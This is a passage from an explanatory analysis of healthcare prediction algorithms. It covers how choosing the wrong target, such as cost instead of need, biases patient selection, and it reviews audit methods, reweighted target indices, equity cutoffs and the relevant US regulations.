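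Two large American trials compared intensive blood pressure treatment, which aimed for a systolic pressure below 120, with standard treatment, which aimed for below 140. SPRINT enrolled people at high risk of heart disease who did not have diabetes, and ACCORD-BP enrolled people with type 2 diabetes. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) combined data on 10,672 of the participants and used a causal forest to estimate how much intensive treatment would lower each person's risk of a cardiovascular event within three years.

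The study compared two rules for choosing whom to treat. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg lowered the risk of the people treated by an average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 9.36 points for treating everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. Doctors would have to treat about 61 people to prevent one event under the first rule and about 11 under the second. Using a standard cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure barely improved on the first rule.

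The second figure is hard to believe. In the whole sample, intensive treatment reduced the event rate by about 1.6 points, from 9.3% to 7.7%. About 80% of participants had a predicted benefit above zero. If treatment lowered their risk by an average of 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 20% by about 30 points for the overall reduction to be only 1.6 points. Harm on that scale is very unlikely, so the true advantage of the benefit rule is probably much smaller. Inoue and colleagues say their approach needs validation in other data.

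Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, ran a harder test on the same two trials. They trained each rule on one trial and tested it on the other, except for two standard risk scores that needed no training. Their measure takes the average benefit among the people a rule ranks highest, subtracts the average benefit among everyone, and averages the difference over every possible cutoff. A rule whose ranking is unrelated to benefit scores zero.

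None of the five rules, three based on risk and two on benefit, scored significantly above zero in either trial (the lowest P value was 0.13). *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) similarly reports that benefit estimates trained on SPRINT were no better than assuming the average benefit for every patient when applied to ACCORD-BP. The trials differed in their patients and procedures, so a rule could work within one and fail in the other. But a rule could also fail at a hospital for the same reason.

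Ranking patients by risk did no better in these results. However, Physician's Weekly reports on another analysis of SPRINT in which people at higher predicted risk gained more from intensive treatment. The two trials had more than 14,000 participants, yet researchers still disagree about whom the treatment helps most. Most programmes for high-risk patients have much less evidence than this treatment does.

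### Ranking Medicaid patients by benefit

Sheth and colleagues tested ranking patients by predicted benefit in a working care-management programme for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The study covered 9,266 patients in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest risk. For the last four months of 2024, one group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk while another ranked them by predicted benefit. Care managers received monthly lists without knowing which method had produced them.

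When the researchers ranked the same patients by risk and by likely benefit, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4%, no more than one would expect from unrelated rankings. Patients ranked high for benefit tended to have newer diagnoses, fewer conditions and more practical problems, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug. At the clinics that used the benefit ranking, patients had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5.

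Halving hospital use by reordering a list would be extraordinary, and the figures give some reason for doubt. Care managers reached only 2,845 of the patients, or 31%. These patients had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for a drop of about 64 across the whole group. The other 28 or so would have to come from patients the care managers never reached. The clinics were not chosen at random, so some other difference between them could explain this. The benefit model was also trained on data from past patients who had or had not engaged with the programme, not on data from a trial. All but one of the authors worked for Waymark, which ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. The study makes a good case for a randomised trial, which would still be needed to confirm the effect.

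Even good estimates of benefit don't help if staff ignore them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme would probably help each jobseeker most, but they largely disregarded the recommendations.

### Better predictions or more places

All of these rules ration a fixed number of places. In the example at the start of this section, with 100 places, ranking by risk prevents 2 events, choosing at random prevents 6 on average, and ranking by benefit prevents 10. With 200 places, everyone gets help and the programme prevents 12 events without any predictions. Liu and colleagues note that adding resources may serve an organisation's goals better than improving how it rations them.

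Juan Carlos Perdomo studied this trade-off in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), which compares the gain in welfare from better predictions with the gain from offering help to more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the idea to programmes whose goal is to reach the people in the worst position, whether or not they would benefit most. Let α be the share of the population the programme can take, R² the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, and V(α, R²) the share of the worst-off people who get a place. Their prediction-access ratio is

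[V(α + Δα, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, R²)]

The ratio is the gain from a little more capacity divided by the gain from a slightly better model. An organisation should expand capacity if this ratio is greater than the cost of the extra capacity divided by the cost of the better model.

Suppose that outcomes and predictions follow a bell curve, and that a programme with places for 10% of the population aims to reach the worst-off 10%. With an R² of 0.20, it reaches about 29% of them. Expanding the programme to 11% of the population adds 2.1 percentage points to that figure, while raising R² to 0.21 adds 0.64. Expanding is therefore the better use of money unless adding one percentage point of capacity costs more than about 3.3 times as much as raising R² by 0.01.

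Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that better prediction is worth most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. In the bell-curve example, the ratio for small steps is about 4.9 at an R² of 0.5, and falls below 1 only when R² is below about 0.02 or above about 0.99. A crude first model can therefore be very valuable, while improving a mediocre one may achieve less than hiring another caseworker. But the costs matter as much as the ratio. Adding a feature to a model may be almost free, or the information needed to improve it may not exist.

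How patients are selected matters more when there are fewer places. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated an emergency department in which a benefit rule produced 18% to 25% more benefit than a risk threshold with the same AUC, and the advantage grew as capacity shrank. This is weak evidence about the size of the gain, because the patients were synthetic and the rule was evaluated with the same benefit figures used to select them.

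The prediction-access ratio counts the people a programme reaches but, like a risk score, doesn't measure whether the programme helps them. A larger Camden programme would have reached more people who were likely to return to hospital, but the trial gives no reason to expect that fewer of them would have returned.

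## How evaluators can detect a wrong target

Developers usually validate a model on data they held back from training, or back-test it on older records. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, found both practices described in 42 responses to a US health agency's request for information. Respondents also recommended comparing predictions with patients' actual outcomes, and doing so separately for each demographic group. This is good advice, but a model with the wrong target can pass all of these checks, because the outcome they use usually comes from the same records as the target.

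In the earlier example, a health system spends an amount equal to need on patients in group A and 0.7 times need on patients in group B. A perfect predictor of cost would show perfect ranking and calibration when tested against cost, both overall and in each group. Developers would also see nothing wrong if they checked the ranking against need within each group separately, because sicker patients cost more than healthier patients in the same group.

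Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose measuring how well a model ranks pairs of people from different groups. For survival times T, their measure is

P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

This statistic is the chance that, when a patient from one group dies before a patient from another, the first patient had the higher risk score. It can also be calculated with need instead of survival. Suppose need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups, and we compare pairs with one patient from each group. The cost model ranks the pair correctly every time the sicker patient is in A, but only 70% of the time when the sicker patient is in B. Both figures are 100% when the outcome is cost, so evaluators can detect the problem with this statistic only if they have a better outcome measure than cost.

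### Comparing groups at the same score

Evaluators can compare how patients from different groups with the same score fare on the intended goal. Researchers used this method in 2019 to expose the problem with the cost-predicting algorithm. It requires each patient's score and group, and a later measure of the goal that developers did not use in training. Evaluators don't need the model itself, so a hospital can audit a product whose workings are secret.

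The work starts before anyone opens the data. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises organisations to begin by stating what an ideal algorithm would tell them. According to TechTarget, the guide recommends a table that sets this ideal target beside the actual one and notes the risk of bias. For three of the models discussed so far, the table might look like this:

| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Patients at risk |
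| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care-management score | Need for extra help | Total cost next year | Those who get less care than they need |
| Transplant Benefit Score | Years of life gained | Years gained within five years | Those who would live far beyond the fifth year |
| Pneumonia models | Risk of death at home | Death in hospital under usual care | Those whom hospital treatment kept alive |

The audit then has four steps.

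1. Choose one or more measures of the ideal target, preferably from a different source than the actual target. If the target comes from bills, a blood test is better than a count of billed procedures.
2. Sort patients into narrow bands by score, and average each measure separately for each group within each band.
3. Plot the averages against the score, with margins of error. The groups' curves should coincide, and they should rise with the score.
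4. Look closely at the band around the cutoff, where a small change in score decides who gets help.

In the hospital example from the start, patients from districts A and B with a score of 20% had the same admission rate, but 25% of those in A and 50% of those in B had a serious need. The hospital could discover this by sending nurses to assess a random sample of these patients. With 40 patients from each district, the 25-point difference would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is enough to show that a gap probably exists but not how big it is.

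Comparing everyone above the cutoff, instead of patients within the same score band, can suggest a bias where there is none. Suppose a score equals need exactly, and the cutoff is 7. If the selected patients have needs of 7, 7 and 10 in one group and 7, 7 and 7 in the other, the averages are 8 and 7, even though the rule treats both groups identically. An average over all the selected patients also reflects how many very sick people each group has, so evaluators can look at patients near the cutoff to see the rule's standard for admission.

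The audit's main weakness is that it can miss a target that is equally wrong for everyone. If cost had nothing to do with need in either group, the two curves would coincide and comparing the groups would show no problem, so evaluators should also check that the curves rise. Another limit is that evaluators will find a disparity only between groups they think to compare. An audit of the liver score that compared men with women could miss the effect of the five-year limit, which depends mostly on age. An audit by age would miss it too if its measure of survival stopped at five years.

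### Retraining on other targets

Evaluators who have the training data can test how the choice of target affects a model. They train one model on each candidate target, keeping the features, method and data split the same, and have each model select the same number of patients. Then they compare how well each model identifies patients with each outcome and which patients it selects. Evaluators need the second comparison because models with fairly similar accuracy can select very different shares of Black patients, as they did in the 2019 study.

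Two models will disagree somewhat by chance, even when they are trained on the same target. Evaluators can estimate how much by training two models on that target with different random samples of the data.

Evaluators can compare two targets by studying the patients on whom the models disagree. Suppose a model trained on the current target and one trained on an alternative each select 100 patients for a programme, and 60 patients are on both lists. Those 60 would get a place either way, so doctors need to review only the 80 patients who are on only one list, without knowing which list each patient came from. If they judge that 18 of the 40 patients chosen only by the current model need the programme, and 30 of the 40 chosen only by the alternative do, then switching targets would reach 12 more patients in need.

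Without a review of this kind, evaluators can learn from retraining only that the choice of target matters. Agreement between the lists is weak evidence that the target is right, because cost, clinic visits and emergency admissions all depend on whether a patient can get to a hospital. Models trained on these targets could select much the same people and all leave out district B.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a way to compare targets with far less data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and estimate from its error curve how much data it needs to learn a group. They report the estimate as a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of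 1 means one group needs twice as much data as the other. A large difference between the estimates for Black and White patients whom a target labels "high risk" suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on care-management data from 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. When total cost defined the high-risk group, the difference was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), or about 1.4 times as much data for one group as for the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. The number of active chronic conditions produced no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, all three targets produced a difference, which was smallest for chronic conditions.

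This result agrees with the 2019 study and needed only a small sample, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and AEquity measures whether the selected patients in two groups are similarly complicated, not whether they are equally in need.

In a test on a national health survey, they compared deaths over different follow-up periods. The difference between Black and White people was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they treated five-year mortality as the least biased label. (Their separate five-year values, 7.0 for White people and 6.6 for Black people, differ by 0.4, not 0.60.) But a programme for people near the end of life needs to know who will die within a year, even if the difference between groups is smaller over five. AEquity can help choose among targets that suit the goal, but someone has to decide which targets those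 are.

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot establish why two groups differ. If it finds a distorted label, developers still need a better one, which may be expensive to collect.

### Running simulated patients through the model

Evaluators who can run a model but can't see its data can test it on invented patients. They start with a realistic patient, change one feature step by step while holding the others fixed, and record the score each time. Then they change features in pairs, since some errors appear only when two features change together. Doctors review the resulting curves and mark any where the score moves the wrong way as a feature changes.

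Researchers found the cancer error in the original liver score this way, and the patient Sarah Meredith used roughly the same method to see how age affected her score.

To test a care-management score, an evaluator could keep a patient's diagnoses and blood results fixed and raise last year's spending from $4,000 to $20,000. If the score rises steeply, it may be measuring access to care as well as illness. It may also be picking up severity that the diagnoses miss, so a steep rise is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the target is wrong.

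Changing a simulated patient's race would not have revealed the flaw in the algorithm from the 2019 study. The algorithm did not use race, so the score would have stayed the same. This is a serious weakness of the test, because swapping race or sex is probably the first thing many people would try.

Evaluators can't test the model on every possible patient. The current liver score uses 22 facts about the patient and donor, and three values of each would give about 31 billion combinations. Some combinations would also describe extremely rare patients, such as a 25-year-old with the illnesses of an 80-year-old, and the model's scores for them would be mostly extrapolation.

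The method also relies on doctors knowing whether a curve should rise or fall. They knew asthma should not protect people from dying of pneumonia, but they may have no firm view about the effect of a missed appointment or a new prescription. They could also approve a curve because it matches a mistaken belief.

### Construct validity and a test of one part of it

All of these methods examine what psychologists call construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if it does not capture some other construct instead. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should predict depression better than it predicts chronic pain, because the two may need different treatment. Discriminant validity is unrelated to discrimination in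 the sense measured by AUC.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. Evaluators name one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible outcome, which the model is not supposed to predict. The model's predictions may correlate somewhat with the impermissible outcome, since the construct may also correlate with it. To pass, the model must predict every permissible outcome better than it predicts the impermissible one.

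The evaluators first use held-out data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome, a step called Platt scaling. They then calculate each person's loss on each outcome. With log loss, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If L̃ is the loss on the impermissible outcome and Lⱼ is the loss on permissible outcome j, the condition is

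E[L̃] > E[Lⱼ] for every j

When there are several permissible outcomes, the evaluators rank each person's losses from smallest to largest. They then shuffle the losses many times to see whether the impermissible outcome's average rank is worse than chance would produce. If it is, that is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have failed or the sample may have been too small.

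#### Law school admissions

Coston tried the test on a model that used applicants' undergraduate grades and law school entrance scores to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race. Whether a person was White was the best predicted outcome for 91% of people, and the P value was close to 1. A version of the model trained to conceal race did not pass either.

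Much of the seemingly damning result for race may come from the data, in which 93% of people were White. After Platt scaling, a score consisting of random numbers would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would appear to predict race much better than grades while containing no information about either.

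Coston argues that the scaling step puts outcomes with different base rates on a common scale. Scaling corrects each set of probabilities, but a 50–50 outcome is still harder to predict than a 93–7 one. Dividing each loss by the loss from always predicting the base rate might make the comparison fairer.

The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, gives better evidence that the original model carried information about race. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for the first-year grades the model was trained to predict and 0.76 for passing the bar. The evidence is much weaker for the version trained to conceal race, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the permissible outcomes.

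#### Arrests in Florida

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was rearrest within two years. The score did not pass when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, so the test could not establish that COMPAS does more than identify young defendants. The base-rate problem arises here too, since far fewer of the high-scoring defendants were under 25 than were rearrested. The AUCs are a better reason for concern, because the score predicted being under 25 (0.69) almost as well as it predicted rearrest (0.70).

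For race, the P value was 0.0255 and the threshold, adjusted for running two tests, was 0.025. COMPAS narrowly failed, and Coston uses the close result to illustrate a limit of the method. A pass would have meant only that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was Black, and rearrest could still be a poor proxy for crime. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use such scores to decide about them too.

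The test depends heavily on which outcome the evaluators forbid. In the 2019 care-management data, Black and White patients had similar average scores, so the score probably contained little information about race. Evaluators could have tested for the actual problem by naming high cost, rather than race, as the impermissible outcome and chronic conditions as the permissible one. But they would have thought to name cost only if they already suspected the problem.

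When a model does not pass, Coston recommends collecting more data and then reconsidering the target, rather than adjusting the model until it passes. Evaluators should also list all the models they plan to test in advance, because the more models they try, the more likely one is to pass by luck.

### A checklist for readmission models

Evaluators can spot some wrong targets by reading a model's documentation with the right questions in mind. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers et al., 2022) provides a list of such questions. Users first describe what the model is for and gather the published evidence on it, then answer questions about six sources of bias. The first question is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Another is whether using the model could perpetuate disparities even if its predictions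 are accurate for every group.

The researchers tried the checklist on four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and Johns Hopkins ACG. They had concerns about the target of all four, because readmission measures the use of health care and some sick patients have trouble getting back to a hospital. All four models had been tested in several hospitals or countries, but none of those tests had compared their performance for Black and White patients.

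A checklist needs no patient data, so a hospital can use it before buying a model. It cannot show how large a problem is, and the answers depend on what developers have published and on the hospital's goal. Wang, Landers and colleagues imagined a hospital that wanted to reduce readmissions, and readmission is a reasonable target for that goal. Their objection to this target is stronger if the hospital wants to find the patients who most need support after going home. The checklist is most useful when the people filling it in have first agreed on the goal.

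### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, introduced earlier with the ovarian tumour model, is the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one. Developers can use it to see whether the model is worth using at the thresholds doctors consider reasonable.

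Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 150 will have high costs and 150 will have a serious need, and the two groups partly overlap. At a threshold of 20%, the penalty for each false positive is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a true positive. Two models each flag 200 patients.

| | Cost model | Need model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients with high costs | 100 | 80 |
| Flagged patients with a serious need | 60 | 92 |
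| Net benefit, counting high costs | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Net benefit, counting serious need | 0.025 | 0.065 |

For example, the top left net benefit is 100/1,000 − 0.25 × 100/1,000 = 0.075. Helping all 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of about −0.06, measured by either outcome, and helping no one would have a net benefit of zero.

If the hospital records costs but not needs, the cost model will look better on its decision curve at this threshold, even though that model reaches 32 fewer patients with a serious need. The curve would also make the choice look more practical than a comparison of AUCs would, because it seems to account for the consequences.

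### What standards and law require

Under the main professional standards, researchers should explain their target. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting guideline published in 2024, asks them to define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose that outcome, and state whether it was assessed consistently across social groups. PROBAST+AI, a tool published in 2025 for reviewing prediction models, includes questions about how researchers defined and measured the outcome. Reviewers also judge whether that outcome fits their own question.

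A careful reviewer could use either document to catch a wrong target, but neither has legal force or requires anyone to compare the target with an independent measure of the goal. For example, a paper could follow TRIPOD+AI by stating that its model predicts next year's cost because cost data are complete and available for everyone.

American law addresses unequal treatment more than prediction targets. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars federally funded health programmes from treating people worse because of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Section 92.210 of a 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers "patient care decision support tools". McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that the rule extends the prohibition to the use of AI, clinical algorithms and similar tools by health care providers and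 certain others.

Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of unequal treatment from using them. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so this duty would probably have covered it. A cost predictor that used only past bills and diagnoses might not fall under the duty to identify tools, although the general prohibition would still apply. The rule does not explicitly require providers to test the target. An audit comparing groups at equal scores would be one sensible way to comply, but a hospital could do much less and still argue that its efforts were reasonable.

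This part of the rule appears to still be in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated other provisions to the extent that they covered gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected sections, and § 92.210 is not among them. According to the notice, provisions the court did not vacate remain in force.

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its first requirements for predictive tools were meant to let doctors and nurses assess algorithms for qualities such as fairness, validity and safety. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reported that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals when ONC issued those requirements.

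From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data and its performance. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule removing the information requirements often called "AI model cards". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), and the final rule eliminated 14. It still removed the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reported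 in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office.

The model cards were a disclosure requirement, which a developer could have met without testing the prediction target. Still, a hospital that knew a tool's intended use and the data behind it could have filled in much of the playbook's table. Once the rule takes effect, hospitals will have to ask for this information, ideally before they sign a contract.

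### When the second measure is also biased

Every test described here needs something besides the target to represent the goal. In an audit, it is a second outcome, and in a sweep of simulated patients, it is the doctors' expectations. Coston's test assumes that the permissible outcomes reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does. If whatever represents the goal has the same fault as the target, a bad model can pass the test.

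In the hospital example, 25% of the patients with a given score in district A have a serious need, compared with 50% in district B. Suppose the hospital has no nurses to spare for home assessments, so it uses recorded diagnoses to measure need. Suppose also that doctors have diagnosed 80% of the serious cases in A but only 40% of those in B, where people seldom see a doctor. The records will then show a serious need in 0.8 × 25% = 20% of patients in A and 0.4 × 50% = 20% of patients in B. Because these rates are equal, the audit finds no bias.

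Evaluators can reduce this danger by using several measures with different weaknesses. Diagnoses depend on patients seeing a doctor, blood tests in hospital records depend on a doctor ordering them, and surveys depend on people answering. All three are unlikely to hide the same gap by the same amount, although people who are hard for doctors to reach may well be hard for survey teams too. Sending nurses to a random sample of homes avoids most of these problems, as long as the nurses can get in and judge patients in both districts by the same standard.

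## Changing the target, changing the allocation rule or not predicting

A hospital whose risk score misses sick patients can train the model on a different target, keep the model but change the rule for allocating places in its programme, or stop using predictions to choose patients. People who agree that a target is wrong often disagree about which option to choose, partly because they disagree about what the programme is for.

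### Several reasonable targets

Changing the target needs no new statistical methods, which is the best argument for it. In the manufacturer's test of the care-management algorithm, changing only the target cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

Choosing a new target can be difficult because an organisation may have several good options. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hiring salespeople. An employer could predict applicants' annual sales, how well they will work with colleagues or whether customers will like them. Even a lender that wants to predict default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default.

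Some organisations combine several targets. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool for deciding which homeless people get housing services first, adds up the predicted chances of three events in the next year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study a general version of this, an index

α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

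in which each ŷ is a prediction of one target and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. Developers first have to put the predictions on a common scale, and the choice of scale can itself affect who is selected. Predicting a single target is the special case in which one weight is 1.

Suppose a hospital has two places and three patients, with predictions in standard deviations above the average.

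| | Predicted cost | Predicted chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Patient 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Patient 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Patient 1 gets a place whatever the weights. The other place goes to Patient 2 if the weight on cost is above 0.44 and to Patient 3 if it is lower.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied this idea to the public version of the care-management data, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the targets. For nearly 5% of patients, the choice of weights determined whether they got a place. The researchers also compared models that predict the same target almost equally well. When the target was total cost, slightly more than 2% of the selected patients could lose their places if one of these models replaced another. When it was chronic conditions, slightly more than 1% could. The paper defines these smaller figures as shares of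 the selected patients only, so the difference in the number of people affected is larger than the difference in percentages.

When the programme had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every set of weights. A hospital can be fairly confident about giving these patients places and can focus its debate about the target on the rest.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The program gave total cost a weight of 0.05, avoidable cost 0 and chronic conditions 0.95. The index was also reasonably good at finding patients with high costs, and the researchers suggest it may be a "best of both worlds" solution.

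That is a little generous, because an index with 95% of its weight on chronic conditions is almost the same as a model that predicts chronic conditions. Maximising one group's share of places is also a different aim from finding the sickest patients. In another experiment, the researchers altered the data so that the group they wanted to favour was mostly middle-aged. An index could then select more of this group than either of its two targets alone, even when neither target ranked the middle-aged highest. A hospital might want that result, but it would be choosing the weights to get a particular mix of patients, and it would need separate evidence that those patients were the ones in need.

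Organisations can simulate the effects of different target definitions before they commit to one. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* describes an open-source tool for doing this, using hiring as its example. Its developers intend it for people without technical training as well as for programmers.

### Equity in the decision rule

Another response is to leave the model alone and change how the hospital uses it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that this is where concern for equity belongs. They imagine a social planner who has a limited number of places and wants to maximise

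Σ ψ_g × θ*(g, x) × t(g, x) × P(g, x)

Here θ*(g, x) is the average outcome of interest among people in group g with features x, t is their chance of getting a place, and P is their share of the population. The weight ψ_g is how much the planner values outcomes in group g, and the sum runs over all groups and features.

The best rule ranks people by ψ_g × θ* and gives out places until none are left. If the last place goes to someone with a weighted value of c, the cutoff for group g is θ* = c/ψ_g. For example, if the cutoff is 0.40 for a group with a weight of 1, it is 0.32 for a disadvantaged group with a weight of 1.25.

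The weights affect only the cutoffs, so a planner who cares a great deal about equity and one who doesn't care about it at all both want the most accurate predictor, with every useful feature included, even group membership. Hiding information from the model would make it worse at ranking people within each group, including the disadvantaged one.

Reserved places work in a similar way. In the earlier cost example, patients in group B cost only 0.7 times as much as equally sick patients in group A. Suppose the groups are the same size, need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both, and the programme can take 30% of all patients. A single cutoff for predicted cost would admit about 42% of group A and 18% of group B. If the hospital instead reserves places for the 30% of each group with the highest predicted costs, it admits everyone with a need above 14 in both. The hospital doesn't need to know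 the figure of 0.7 to do this, but it does need to know that the two groups are equally sick, because 30% would be too few places for group B if that group were sicker.

#### When the target is biased

Rambachan and colleagues allow for a biased target. In their hiring example, the employer has only performance reviews, which may be unfair to some workers. The planner trains the model to predict the reviews, then uses her prior beliefs about their bias to convert those predictions into estimates of productivity. She ignores the data only if she believes the reviews contain no information about productivity.

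The argument is correct, but it depends on the planner's beliefs about the hardest question, which is how far cost understates need. A hospital that predicts cost can't learn this from its cost records. If it simply lowers the cutoff for group B by a convenient amount, it has not followed this procedure.

A lower cutoff also doesn't correct errors within a group. Suppose one patient in group B has a need of 10 but gets only half the care they need, so their care costs 5. Another has a need of 6 and gets all the care they need, which costs 6. No single cutoff for group B's predicted costs can admit the first patient and turn away the second. The planner in the model could rank them correctly if she could tell from the features who had poor access to care and knew how much to adjust for it. A hospital without that knowledge would do better to look for another target.

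Doctors estimate how well kidneys work from the level of creatinine in the blood. Some of their formulas have included a correction for race based on a mistaken belief. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black participants and attributed them to greater muscle mass, which it calls a misconception and a stereotype. The formulas that followed gave Black patients estimates 16% to 18% higher, which made their disease look less severe and delayed treatment. In 2021, two leading American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

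Rambachan and colleagues also consider how a government should regulate private firms, some of which want to discriminate. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which features predict the outcome and hold every firm to the same rule. The best policy is then to let firms use any predictive feature, and firms discriminate less than when people make the decisions unaided. But this part of the paper sets aside the difference between the measured outcome and the outcome of interest. The result is therefore little reassurance about the care-management algorithm, which would have disadvantaged Black patients even if every hospital using it had good intentions.

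#### Legal limits and welfare

American law makes group-specific cutoffs risky. It distinguishes disparate treatment (roughly, treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (using a rule that affects groups differently). Kasy (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that a rule with a disparate impact may still be lawful if it serves a "business necessity". A hospital that set a lower cutoff for Black patients would be using race openly and invite a claim of disparate treatment. Predicting illness instead of cost avoids this. The index that Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe is harder to classify, because developers use race to choose the weights but not to score individual patients.

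Kasy objects to most definitions of fairness because they treat the decision-maker's objective as legitimate and count only departures from it as bias. In one of his examples, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. An economist then testifies that the system is unbiased, since it maximises profits as intended.

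Kasy would ask instead how the decisions affect people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. Social weights can express this priority if they multiply each person's benefit from getting a place. If a hospital applied them to predicted risk, it could favour a disadvantaged group and still choose the members it could help least.

### Against predictive optimization

The most sweeping response is to stop allocating by prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use that term for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about the person accordingly. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they collected 47 examples, and they examined eight closely, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-welfare tool and Optum's Impact Pro. They argue that seven flaws recur:

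- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student whom a model expects to drop out may be planning to move to another city, so extra support would do little to prevent it.
- The target differs from the construct.
- The training data do not match the people the model is used on. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
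- Many outcomes are hard to predict. The software company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a later study found 0.63.
- Technical fixes cannot remove every disparity. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model that is calibrated for both will have unequal false positive rates.
- People can't easily contest the decisions. Explaining them and hearing appeals would use up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.
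- People adapt their behaviour to the score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most could guess which answer looks better.

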